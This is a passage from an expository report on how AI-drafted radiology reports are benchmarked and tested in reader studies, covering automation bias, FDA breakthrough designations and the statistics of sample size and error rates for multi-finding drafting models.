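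### Different answers to the same question

The RadLE team ran each model three times on the same cases and measured the agreement between runs with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.41 for Grok-4 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 got nearly every case wrong in every run, and kappa is a weak measure of consistency when scores barely vary, so Datta and colleagues are misleading when they call its result poor reproducibility.

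Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 26, 29.5 and 30 out of 50 in three runs in November. The total is fairly stable, but a patient gets a draft from only one run, and two runs with the same total can fail on different cases.

Prompts and settings change the results too. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high improved its RadLE score by one percentage point, but the model took six times as long. In the experiments with missing images, a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence made most models more likely to describe images that weren't there. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on most types of question. A benchmark score therefore applies only to the model version, prompt and settings tested.

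### What a benchmark can rule out

Benchmarks are most useful for rejecting models. LLaVA-Med-7B's answers don't depend on the X-ray, so there is no point in recruiting 12 radiologists for a reader study of it. A model that can't locate lesions without help is also not ready to measure them in a draft report.

A high score is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how a radiologist's report would change. Readers using OsteoDetect, for example, still found a smaller share of fractures than the software did alone. A model that finds fewer abnormalities than a radiologist can still help if it catches the ones the radiologist misses.

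Models seem to have difficulty with different things than people do. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) compared models and people on 828 questions from Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The correlation between a question's difficulty for people and its difficulty for models was only 0.40. If the same is true of X-rays, a model might catch some of what radiologists miss. But radiologists would have trouble predicting where a draft is likely to be wrong, and might check the draft less carefully when a case looks easy to them.

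How the model presents its answer also matters. In a study of chest imaging led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital, good explanations from a language model made readers more likely to accept correct advice but could also make them rely too much on wrong suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that readers' expertise may offer some protection against this. Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore have opposite effects on a radiologist's accuracy if one is more persuasive when it is wrong.

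## Reader studies of AI-drafted reports

Since 2023, about a dozen studies have given radiologists AI-written drafts, and most compared the resulting reports with ones written without drafts. Most of the studies were small, and nearly all used models trained for radiology.

### Flamingo-CXR

The first such study, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), came from Google. It introduced Flamingo-CXR, a general vision-language model fine-tuned on chest X-rays and reports from an American hospital and an Indian hospital group. Sixteen radiologists in India assessed the model's output. In one test, a radiologist corrected the model's draft, and two radiologists then compared the corrected draft with a report an expert had written without AI.

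At least one of the two radiologists judged the corrected draft at least as good as the expert's report in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones, which came from intensive care. This standard is easy to meet, since two people choosing at random between "better", "equal" and "worse" would meet it in eight cases out of nine. In about a third of the intensive-care cases, both radiologists preferred the report written without the model.

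The model's unedited reports also did better on the Indian cases. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* gives the figures from the final publication. At least half of the raters judged the model's report equal or preferable to the clinician's in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in the other.

Tanno and colleagues also found that the model and the radiologists tended to make different mistakes. The model's errors most often concerned the finding or its location, while the radiologists' errors most often concerned the finding or its severity. The two together might therefore do better than either alone, but a preference test can't confirm this, because a rater may prefer a clear, complete-looking report that misses something. The study also didn't measure whether drafts saved time.

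### Chest X-ray drafts in the laboratory

Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues ran a study closer to the reader studies the FDA expects. Five radiologists reported 758 chest X-rays from a public collection without AI, then reported them again starting from drafts by AIRead, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for abnormalities in the outline of the centre of the chest, and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the lining around the lungs. Two experienced chest radiologists rated the reports, and the median ratings for agreement and quality were the same with and without drafts.

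All five radiologists worked unaided first and then with drafts, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from having seen the X-rays before. The FDA has objected to this order of reading.

Hong's group ran a similar study with 756 chest X-rays and another model, KARA-CXR, whose drafts contained findings but no conclusions or recommendations. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the group suggested that future studies examine how growing confidence in AI affects radiologists' decisions. A study of one or two sessions can't show what radiologists do after a year of mostly good drafts.

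### Drafts in live care

The largest published test was at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. Its researchers trained a small model on the group's own X-rays and reports. The model received the current X-ray, one earlier X-ray, the reason for the exam and the radiologist's name. Its draft appeared in the usual reporting software as an optional template.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from a generative AI model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model. The radiologists clearly didn't sign every draft unread, since their changes amounted to about 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and about 63% for other body parts.

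Other radiologists then rated 400 reports written with drafts and 400 written without, not knowing which were which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Seventeen reports written with drafts and 16 written without later needed a correction.

These results are reassuring, but they could easily miss moderate harm. Suppose 5% of unaided reports contain a serious error and AI drafts raise that to 8%. A simple comparison of 400 unaided reports with 400 AI-drafted ones would miss the increase more often than not. Later corrections are an even weaker measure, because a hospital only corrects errors that someone notices. Radiologists also chose when to use the template, so they may have avoided it for awkward cases.

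Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested AI-drafted reports for 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited a draft from the model Janus-Pro-CXR, and another wrote a report unaided. A senior radiologist reviewed and finalised the reports before they were used in care. Experts gave the junior radiologists' reports an average quality score of 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without.

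This design protects patients better than Northwestern's because a second doctor checked every report. But it is a weaker test of the drafts' effect, because different radiologists worked in the two arms. If the radiologists who received drafts happened to be slightly better, their reports would have scored higher even if the drafts didn't help. The statistical test compared results across the 296 patients, so its very narrow margin of error leaves out differences between radiologists, which an MRMC analysis would include.

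### A reference standard that included the drafts

Drafting is harder for CT, where one examination contains hundreds of images and the report is longer. *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from a2z Radiology AI, whose triage software the FDA cleared that year. The tested system detects 63 findings and puts them into a structured draft. Seven radiologists each reported 50 scans, switching every five cases between working from drafts and working unaided. Every scan showed at least one of 16 acute conditions.

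With drafts, the radiologists reported 86% of the acute conditions that the consensus counted as present, compared with 63% without. They agreed with the consensus about absent conditions equally well with or without drafts. They also felt more confident with drafts and found the work less demanding.

The consensus used to score each reader could repeat the AI's errors. The investigators built it from the other six readers' reports, about half of which would have started from the same AI draft. Suppose a draft wrongly reports an inflamed bowel. If three of the six leave the error in and one unaided reader makes the same mistake, a majority agrees that the bowel is inflamed. The seventh reader would then be scored as correct for accepting the draft.

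Some of the rise from 63% to 86% may well be real, since radiologists do miss acute findings on these scans. But a draft that made everyone agree would have looked good in this study even if it was wrong. The test of agreement also treated the readings as independent. Drafts didn't significantly change overall agreement with the consensus across the 16 conditions.

### How much time a draft saves

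The evidence on reporting time is stronger, partly because time can be measured without a reference standard. Several smaller or less detailed studies add to it. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes Northwestern's later use of drafts for CT. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* tested a tool that suggests parts of a report as the radiologist writes. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) presents a model that drafts structured CT reports, and *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* timed two specialists with AI assistance.

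| Source | Readers and cases | Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Imaging | 5 radiologists, 758 chest X-rays | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 42% |
| Radiology Business | 5 radiologists, 756 chest X-rays | 25.8 seconds | About 19 seconds | About 25% |
| Huang and colleagues | Live care, 11,980 X-rays in each arm | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Junior radiologists, 296 patients in live care | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds | 18.3% |
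| *Enhancing radiology workflows* | 3 radiologists, 50 chest X-rays | Not compared here | Not compared here | 7.8%, not significant |
| Carey | Live care, 52,230 CT scans in total | About 24 minutes | 5.7 minutes less | Nearly a quarter |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | Radiologists reading CT scans | 26.25 minutes | 13.13 minutes | 50% |
| *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting* | The more experienced of 2 specialists, 30 MRI scans | 1.43 minutes | 0.93 minutes | 35% |

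Absolute times aren't comparable across studies, because some measured only a few seconds of writing and others a whole CT interpretation. The percentages suggest that drafts reduce the time taken by perhaps 15% to 25% in live care, less than in the best laboratory results. Even that range is uncertain, since the margin of error in the first Northwestern study runs from about 8 to 51 seconds saved per X-ray.

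Averages also hide large differences between radiologists. One of the five in Hong's first study, who was sceptical of the drafts throughout, took longer with them than without. In the study of partial suggestions, radiologists who accepted more of the suggestions saved more time, up to 27%. Elad Walach, the head of Aidoc, told Palmer that a draft doesn't help if radiologists don't trust it or if it handles only simple cases.

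This makes time saved an awkward measure of success. A radiologist can save time safely by looking at the image properly before accepting a correct draft, but accepting it without looking saves even more. Investigators can distinguish the two behaviors only by checking what radiologists do when the draft is wrong. *NV-Reason-CT* reports the largest saving in the table but acknowledges that diagnostic accuracy and clinical safety still need separate evaluation.

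### Drafts from general-purpose models

None of the chest X-ray or CT drafts described so far came from a general-purpose assistant that read the images itself. Almost no studies have given radiologists drafts from such an assistant and then assessed the reports they signed.

Bai and colleagues come closest, in a separate test where experts scored unedited reports that three models had written for 300 chest X-rays. The general-purpose models ChatGPT 4o and Janus-Pro averaged 1.70 and 1.57. Fine-tuning Janus-Pro on X-rays to make Janus-Pro-CXR roughly doubled its average score, to 3.22.

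The gap may partly reflect style, since the evaluators could easily recognise reports by the two general-purpose models. ChatGPT 4o is also several generations old, and newer assistants do much better on difficult radiology cases, so the result is poor evidence about the assistants of late 2026. It better supports the conclusion that a good result for a fine-tuned product can't be assumed to hold for the general-purpose model it came from.

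Other studies give general-purpose models text instead of images. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* reports a reader study in which six radiologists made diagnoses from the written findings of 500 brain MRI reports, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a diagnosis and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, GPT-4.1 and a specialised model each wrote conclusions for 200 cancer CT reports from the same findings. In both studies a radiologist had already read the scans, so neither tested drafting from images.

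### How a draft can mislead

Suppose a chest X-ray shows pneumonia at the base of the right lung and a small nodule partly hidden behind the heart. A model drafts: "Mild atelectasis at the right lung base. Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib. Heart size is normal." The draft mislabels the pneumonia as atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), omits the nodule, and includes a rib fracture that never occurred.

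Suppose a draft report describes atelectasis at the right lung base, and the radiologist sees a shadow there. Because the draft seems correct, the radiologist may keep the word "atelectasis" without asking whether pneumonia would fit better. A radiologist writing without a draft would have to choose the word. This effect, in which an initial answer pulls later judgement towards it, is called anchoring.

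The nodule is harder to catch because the draft doesn't mention it. A radiologist who edits sentence by sentence knows where on the X-ray to check each claim, but can miss a nodule that no claim describes. Finding it would take a full search of the X-ray, and doing one every time would use up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

The healed fracture is invented, but its wording is ordinary. Checking it requires following one rib along its length, and the fracture would hardly matter if it were real, so a busy radiologist might leave it in. The finding then enters the patient's record, where another doctor may read it as evidence of an old injury.

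Omissions seem to be more common than false statements. The systematic review of machine-written reports describes a large study in which radiologists rated unedited AI reports on chest X-rays. They found something missing in 18.5% of the ratings and something false in 11.3%. The figures for radiologists' reports were 17.8% and 9.7%, so the model wasn't much worse. But when an AI draft omits a nodule, the radiologist reviewing it may be less likely to find the nodule, a risk that doesn't arise when radiologists write reports without a draft.

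A more serious example comes from Northwestern, where researchers tested a system that used the model's reports to flag unexpected collapsed lungs. They ran it in shadow deployment, meaning on live cases but with the alerts kept from clinicians. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that needed an alert. In the other nine, the model's report stated that there was no significant collapse. Radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, the kind of case where a confident negative sentence could sway the decision.

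Radiologists catch some types of error more easily than others. *ReXErr* (2024), which presents a method for adding realistic errors to reports, describes mentions of nonexistent earlier scans as relatively easy to detect, and false findings and omissions as more clinically problematic and often unnoticed. Hong, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they tend to be weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and that they can still invent things.

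### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. The investigators had chosen the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that they came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results.

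| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are very large, but they are measured against readings that had correct help, so they include the loss of a useful hint as well as the harm from a bad one. A suggestion was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than hospitals would tolerate from a real product. A lower error rate might do less damage overall, but it might also make each error more convincing, because readers would have less reason to doubt the suggestions.

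Filippo Pesapane and colleagues used subtler errors. Without telling the six radiologists, they shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations on 200 mammograms by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%).

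Asking radiologists to read the image unaided first gave little protection by itself. This is discouraging because the investigators recommend it as one of the safeguards. It may still help alongside other precautions, such as recording the first answer and training staff on common AI errors.

The rates were much lower, at 18% and 17%, when readers saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. But the heatmaps came in the last of three sessions, so readers may have become more wary with practice. The study is good evidence that wrong advice sways radiologists, but half its mammograms showed cancer, so it is not good evidence of how often this happens in ordinary screening.

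### What readers do when the AI misses something

A study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham used a commercial product's real errors instead of planted ones, and tracked readers' eye movements. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

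In 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The product shows a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. The result suggests that omissions deserve more attention than false findings in a drafting device, although sentences in a report don't normally come with scores.

Eye tracking showed that when the AI had missed the cancer, readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and for slightly less time on each. These changes are small compared with the loss of sensitivity. Readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, though an average over the whole image could also hide a failure to look at one area.

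A large drop in readers' sensitivity on the cases an AI misses doesn't prove that the AI does harm overall. Suppose it finds 90% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the rest. That lowers their sensitivity across all cancers by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the cancers the AI finds would offset. If the AI finds only 70%, the gain would have to be almost 14 points. The same arithmetic applies to drafted reports, which could help overall with common findings but do harm with rare ones that the model often omits.

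Percentages from mammogram studies may not carry over to chest X-ray drafts. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, found that AI marks changed how long readers looked, how soon their gaze reached a lesion and how much of the lungs it covered. It also concluded that responses to AI marks vary across types of imaging.

### Planted errors in draft reports

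Only one of these experiments planted errors in drafts that radiologists then had to edit and sign. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft a report for each of 20 chest CT scans, working only from the original radiologist's report. The study therefore did not test GPT-4's ability to read images. For half the cases, they had it introduce one to three errors, such as false or missing findings. One qualified radiologist and two trainees then edited either a draft or the standard template for a normal scan.

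Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with AI drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in reports that started from a draft and 0.38 in reports that did not. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may save time without loss of accuracy, even when some contain errors.

The study is too small to support much confidence in that, with only 59 reports, 30 of them written from drafts. A rough 95% range for the drafts' effect, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from eliminating nearly all errors to adding about 0.2 per report, more than half the unaided rate. The investigators counted errors in the signed reports, which is the right outcome for patients, but that count doesn't show what share of the planted errors the readers caught.

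The software also made false findings easier to notice than omissions, because it highlighted every statement of an abnormality in the draft, whether true or false. Where the draft omitted a finding, the reader saw only an ordinary, unhighlighted sentence. Many commercial tools might sensibly use the same highlighting, and a larger study should report the two kinds of error separately.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps someone find its mistakes. One radiologist reviewed 100 draft reports alongside the X-rays and judged that 8 contained significant errors. Two weeks later, the radiologist reviewed them again with the model's step-by-step reasoning and found errors in 11, including the original 8.

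If the second set of judgements was right, the first review had passed at least three faulty drafts out of 11, even though the radiologist's only task was to look for errors. Seeing the reasoning may have helped the radiologist catch them, or a second, longer look may have been enough. Median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. That 18-second increase is more than the 14 seconds that drafts saved in Hong's first study, so showing the reasoning for every case could cancel out the time saved.

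The effect of fluent writing is still largely unmeasured. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, well-written text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Investigators could test it fairly simply by giving radiologists the same wrong finding as a mark, a label or a finished sentence, and comparing how often they accept it in each form.

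### The three products with breakthrough designation

Three companies have announced FDA breakthrough designations for software that drafts chest X-ray or other radiology reports. A designation means that a product might improve the diagnosis or treatment of a serious condition, not that anyone has shown it does. The breakthrough programme covers nearly 1,300 products and offers closer contact with the agency, flexible trial designs where appropriate, and priority in review. Palmer notes that the FDA doesn't usually explain why a product qualified, even to its maker.

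Cognita Chest X-Ray came first, in March 2026. In *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, Hall (2026) reports the company's preliminary internal results, in which radiologists interpreted X-rays 18% more efficiently with the model and detection of various findings improved by 16% to 65%. The efficiency figure is believable because it is close to the savings in live care elsewhere. The detection figures mean little without the baseline detection rates. A relative improvement of 65% could raise the number of abnormalities found from 20 in 100 to 33, or from 60 to 99.

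In June, Aidoc announced an FDA Breakthrough Device Designation, limited to four findings, for First Read, its software for drafting radiology reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias as known risks of such software but gives no reader results for First Read. The announcement instead says that First Read shares its architecture with Aidoc's cleared triage software for abdominal CT, which the company tested without readers.

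Harrison.ai followed on 27 November. Its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes a pilot reader study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). The company also reports that, across 14 important types of finding, the draft contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The 63% is useful, but like the claim for the mammography software Second Look, it doesn't measure what radiologists do with correct suggestions. If radiologists accepted two-thirds of them, they would recover about 42 of every 100 missed abnormalities. The company would have to weigh that gain against any abnormalities that radiologists would have found alone but overlooked because the draft left them out. A reader study can measure both the gain and the loss if the company scores the signed reports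 against an independent reference standard.

An earlier Harrison.ai model has had a larger outside test, though it again involved no editing. At the American College of Radiology's 2025 meeting, 113 radiologists made 2,840 blinded assessments of 117 chest X-ray reports. They found 65.4% of the model's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of those written by radiologists, according to a report on Business Wire. By that standard, a radiologist using the model would have had to correct about one draft in three, while about one in five reports by colleagues would also have needed correction.

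Harrison.ai states that only 16% of devices with breakthrough designation have been authorised, although that figure includes recent designations whose makers may not have applied yet. The company has obtained clearance for two of its four designated products.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the FDA had authorised any device that drafts reports from images. The practices using these tools in research studies see enough patients to measure accuracy properly, but so far the companies have mainly publicised gains in speed and detection.

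## Why a single reader study cannot cover a model built for many tasks

Each of the drafting studies tested a model on one kind of examination, most often the chest X-ray, but a general-purpose model will attempt a report on any image a radiologist gives it. The classic reader study is designed for much simpler software. The FDA's guidance on these studies describes a detection device as a scheme for finding one type of abnormality, or several such schemes running in parallel. A maker can test each scheme separately, but a model that writes whole reports is harder to divide into parts that can be tested this way.

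### Findings, truth and ratings

To write "Moderate right pleural effusion, larger than before," a model must correctly identify whether there is fluid around the lung, which side it is on, how much there is and how the amount has changed. If it gets each of these right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole sentence is right only 81% of the time. Palmer reports that drafts could contain thousands of different findings, and Louis Blankemeier of Cognita said testing every one "would be infeasible".

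Findings also occur together, and 100 findings make 4,950 possible pairs. *MRI2Rep* (2026) presents a model that writes reports on liver MRI scans. The model scored 38.4% for describing lesions on scans with one lesion and 21.7% on scans with two or more. Investigators who limited each case to one abnormality, which makes scoring easier, would have seen only the higher score.

The more findings a model checks for, the more likely its draft is to include a false one. Suppose a model checks each X-ray for 100 findings, with a specificity of 99% for each. If the errors are independent, 63% of healthy patients will get a draft with at least one false finding. Reducing that share to 5% would require a specificity of about 99.95% for each finding. To confirm that specificity for just one finding, investigators would need to test the model on about 6,000 X-rays without the finding and see no false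 alarms.

The classic design also needs a definite answer for every case. If experts agree that a heart is "borderline enlarged", a draft that calls it normal is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much an error matters, which depends on the patient. Leaving out an old rib fracture hardly matters when the doctor is looking for pneumonia, but it could matter a great deal when the doctor suspects abuse.

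Ratings are also a problem, because calculating an AUC for each finding in a report would require the radiologist to rate every finding on the list. That would be tedious, and it would bias the results, because a radiologist who has to rate the chance of a collapsed lung will look for one. The form would help radiologists catch the omissions whose effect the study is supposed to measure.

Without ratings, investigators lose the measure that separates radiologists' skill from their caution. They can partly make up for this by counting missed findings and false findings separately, because a draft that merely led radiologists to mention more would reduce missed findings but increase false ones.

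### A device that doesn't stay fixed

According to the FDA's 2024 background paper, slightly rewording a request can change a generative model's output, and testing every conceivable input would be unreasonable. The range of possible outputs may also be too large for traditional testing, according to the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). If a department lets its radiologists choose among ten prompts and two reasoning settings, it is in effect using 20 devices, and a reader study of one combination is weak evidence about the other 19.

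A model can produce different drafts from the same prompt. Suppose it omits a certain nodule in one run out of five. If the investigators store one draft and show it to all 12 readers, either every reader gets a draft that mentions the nodule or none does, and recruiting more readers won't average out this variation. Generating a new draft for each reader would, but the readers would then edit different texts. Storing two or three drafts per X-ray and dividing them among the readers is a reasonable compromise.

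The FDA's guidance on reader studies lists factors that affect performance, including the user's knowledge of what the software is designed to mark. A radiologist using DeepHealth's Chest XRay knows that broken ribs are not among its four categories and searches for them unaided. Nobody can supply a list of categories for a general-purpose assistant, so readers in a study would have to guess what it covers, and radiologists at another hospital might guess differently.

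A company that builds on such a model also can't easily show that its test cases weren't in the model's training data. According to the 2024 background paper, the datasets are often so large that even the model's developers can't know everything in them. Unpublished images taken after the model's training ended would solve this for the first test. But running the test may send those images to the model's developer, so if the company wants to reuse the cases for the next version, its contract must forbid the developer from training on them.

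The developer also decides when to release the next version. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Part of the problem for a reader study is timing. If the study takes eight months and the developer replaces the model every four, the results will apply to a version that radiologists may no longer be able to use.

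### How many cases a list of findings needs

For a narrow device, the number of cases is manageable. Suppose a model's true sensitivity for a finding is about 90%, and investigators want an estimate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of positive cases:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138

If the finding occurs in 1 of every 1,000 examinations, collecting 138 cases takes about 138,000 consecutive examinations. That is nearly as many as the 145,063 chest X-rays in a year at the hospital described earlier.

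Enrichment avoids the wait, but radiologists still have to read the cases. The table assumes one finding per case and 12 radiologists who read every case with and without the software.

| Findings | Positive cases | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 3,312 |
| 4, as in DeepHealth's device | 552 | 13,248 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 331,200 |

Each of the 12 radiologists would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to complete their share of the 331,200 readings at the average reporting times in Northwestern's study of live X-ray drafting.

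Investigators could use fewer cases, because an average across twelve readers is more precise than one reader's result. If the readers' hits and misses on the same case have a correlation of 0.3, about 50 positive cases per finding would give the same margin of error for the average of those twelve readers, though not for radiologists in general. This would reduce the total to about 120,000 readings. Using cases with three findings each would reduce it to about 40,000, but some findings would then be harder to describe because of the others. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main challenge in confirming that generative devices work in clinical use, and notes that the FDA has asked for suggestions.

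### What a clean run of drafts can show

A company might skip the list of findings and count serious errors in ordinary drafts instead. Suppose experts check 300 drafts and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate could still be nearly 1%. When no errors are found, the upper 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of drafts.

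| Drafts checked, with no serious errors | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty drafts a year at the hospital above |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 1,450 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 145 |

A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

These limits apply to the average draft, so they offer little reassurance about rare diseases. Suppose a model always misses a finding that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 patients. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 X-rays shows the finding, in which case this failure can't affect the result. With 3,000 X-rays, the chance is still 5%.

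### Correcting for a hundred claims

Correcting for multiple claims also requires more cases as the list grows. If a model has no effect on any of 100 findings and investigators test each at the usual 5% level, an average of five will show a statistically significant effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of claims, so investigators test each of the 100 at 0.05%. To keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they then need about 2.4 times as many cases for each finding as they would at 5%. With four claims, they need only 1.4 times as many.

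This correction applies when a maker wants to keep whichever claims succeed. If the FDA required the model to pass on every finding, no correction would be necessary, because one lucky result wouldn't be enough. But a good product could then fail by chance. If it had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would pass all of four tests only 41% of the time and would almost never pass all of 100. Even with a 99% chance on each test, it would pass all 100 only 37% of the time.

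The maker of a general-purpose model could make a single claim, that its drafts improve reports overall. In its guidance, the FDA doesn't expect a study to have enough cases for a significant result in each subgroup unless the maker claims something about that subgroup. A single claim therefore keeps the study to a feasible size, but improvement on common findings could hide worse reports on a rare and dangerous one.

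### Designs that need fewer readings

Current rules don't explicitly require a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study. In its account of Harrison.ai's petition, the ACR notes that alternatives to these studies would particularly help makers of devices that detect multiple findings.

Investigators could sample findings as well as patients. From a list of 100 findings, they could test the ten most dangerous thoroughly and draw 20 of the other 90 at random, giving common findings a higher chance of selection. With 138 positive cases for each dangerous finding and 20 for each sampled one, they would need 1,780 positive cases, compared with 13,800 if they tested all 100 findings with 138 cases each. The sample supports a conclusion about average performance on the other 90 findings, but it can easily miss a weakness limited to a few of them. If the model fails badly on three of the 90, a simple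 random draw of 20 has a 47% chance of including none of the three.

Testing each dangerous finding separately prevents a good average from hiding a failure on one of them, such as collapsed lung. Makers can use the findings that the ACR already classes as actionable, which include the 14 in Harrison.ai's announcement. At 138 cases each, 14 findings would take 1,932 positive cases, which is reasonable for a test without readers. But hospitals would probably supply many textbook examples, because those are the cases that doctors diagnosed and labelled. The model may do worse on subtle cases.

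Investigators could instead score the whole report by its clinically significant errors, which would remove the need for the list. Experts can apply such a standard consistently. In the liver MRI study, two radiologists judged 40 AI reports and 60 original reports without knowing which were which. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports and 95% and 100% of the originals, and their agreement was almost perfect. But with only 40 AI reports, the margin of error on the 75% is about 13 points. A single count of errors also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a wrongly placed catheter, unless the investigators agree on weights beforehand.

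Investigators can then run a noninferiority test on the errors in signed reports written with and without drafts. Suppose 5% of unaided reports contain a serious error, and the investigators will accept an increase of up to two percentage points. If drafts make no difference, they need about 1,860 reports in each arm for an 80% chance of showing noninferiority. With a one-point margin, they need about 7,460 per arm. Either margin is hard to defend. At the hospital above, a two-point margin would allow about 2,900 more reports with serious errors a year.

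None of these comparisons reliably shows what radiologists do when a good model makes a rare mistake, because the mistake may hardly ever occur in the study. Investigators can address this by planting errors. To estimate an 80% catch rate with a margin of error of 5 points, they need about 246 independent chances for a reader to catch an error. If 1% of drafts contained one, that would take 24,600 readings, so in practice they have to plant errors more often than a good model would make them. Readers may then become suspicious and catch more than they would at work. The planted errors must also resemble the model's own, or the study will measure how well radiologists catch a different kind of error.

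Finally, investigators can use a split-plot study, in which they divide the readers into groups and give each group its own set of cases. Everyone in a group reads all of its cases both with and without drafts. The earlier example had 12 readers and an expected AUC gain of 0.04. Splitting those readers into three groups of four, each with its own full-sized set of X-rays, lowers the standard error from 0.017 to 0.013 without adding any readings. However, the study then needs three times as many X-rays, each with a reference standard. Individual radiologists also become harder to compare, because a group that does badly may have had harder cases.

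### A workable study of chest X-ray drafts

These designs work best in combination. Suppose a hospital group wants to use a general-purpose model to draft reports on adult chest X-rays. It first fixes the model version, the prompt, the settings and the inputs, which are the current X-ray, the most recent earlier one and the reason for the examination. Radiologists can't change the prompt, and the software rejects children's X-rays and other body parts. These limits in effect turn an open-ended model into a single-purpose drafting device. Without them, radiologists could use the model in ways the study didn't test.

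The group also writes down its scoring rules and pass marks before seeing any results. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a similar idea in the FDA's discussion paper, in which sponsors would specify the scope, scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. Innolitics adds that the adjudicators should be independent of the sponsor and the model's developer.

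The first stage needs no readers, so the group spends nothing on them if the model fails it. The model drafts reports on 1,380 X-rays, 138 for each of ten dangerous findings, and on 1,000 X-rays with none of those findings. It drafts each report three times, and once more with the reason for the examination reworded. The investigators also withhold some images and swap others between patients, to check that the model isn't writing plausible reports from the text alone.

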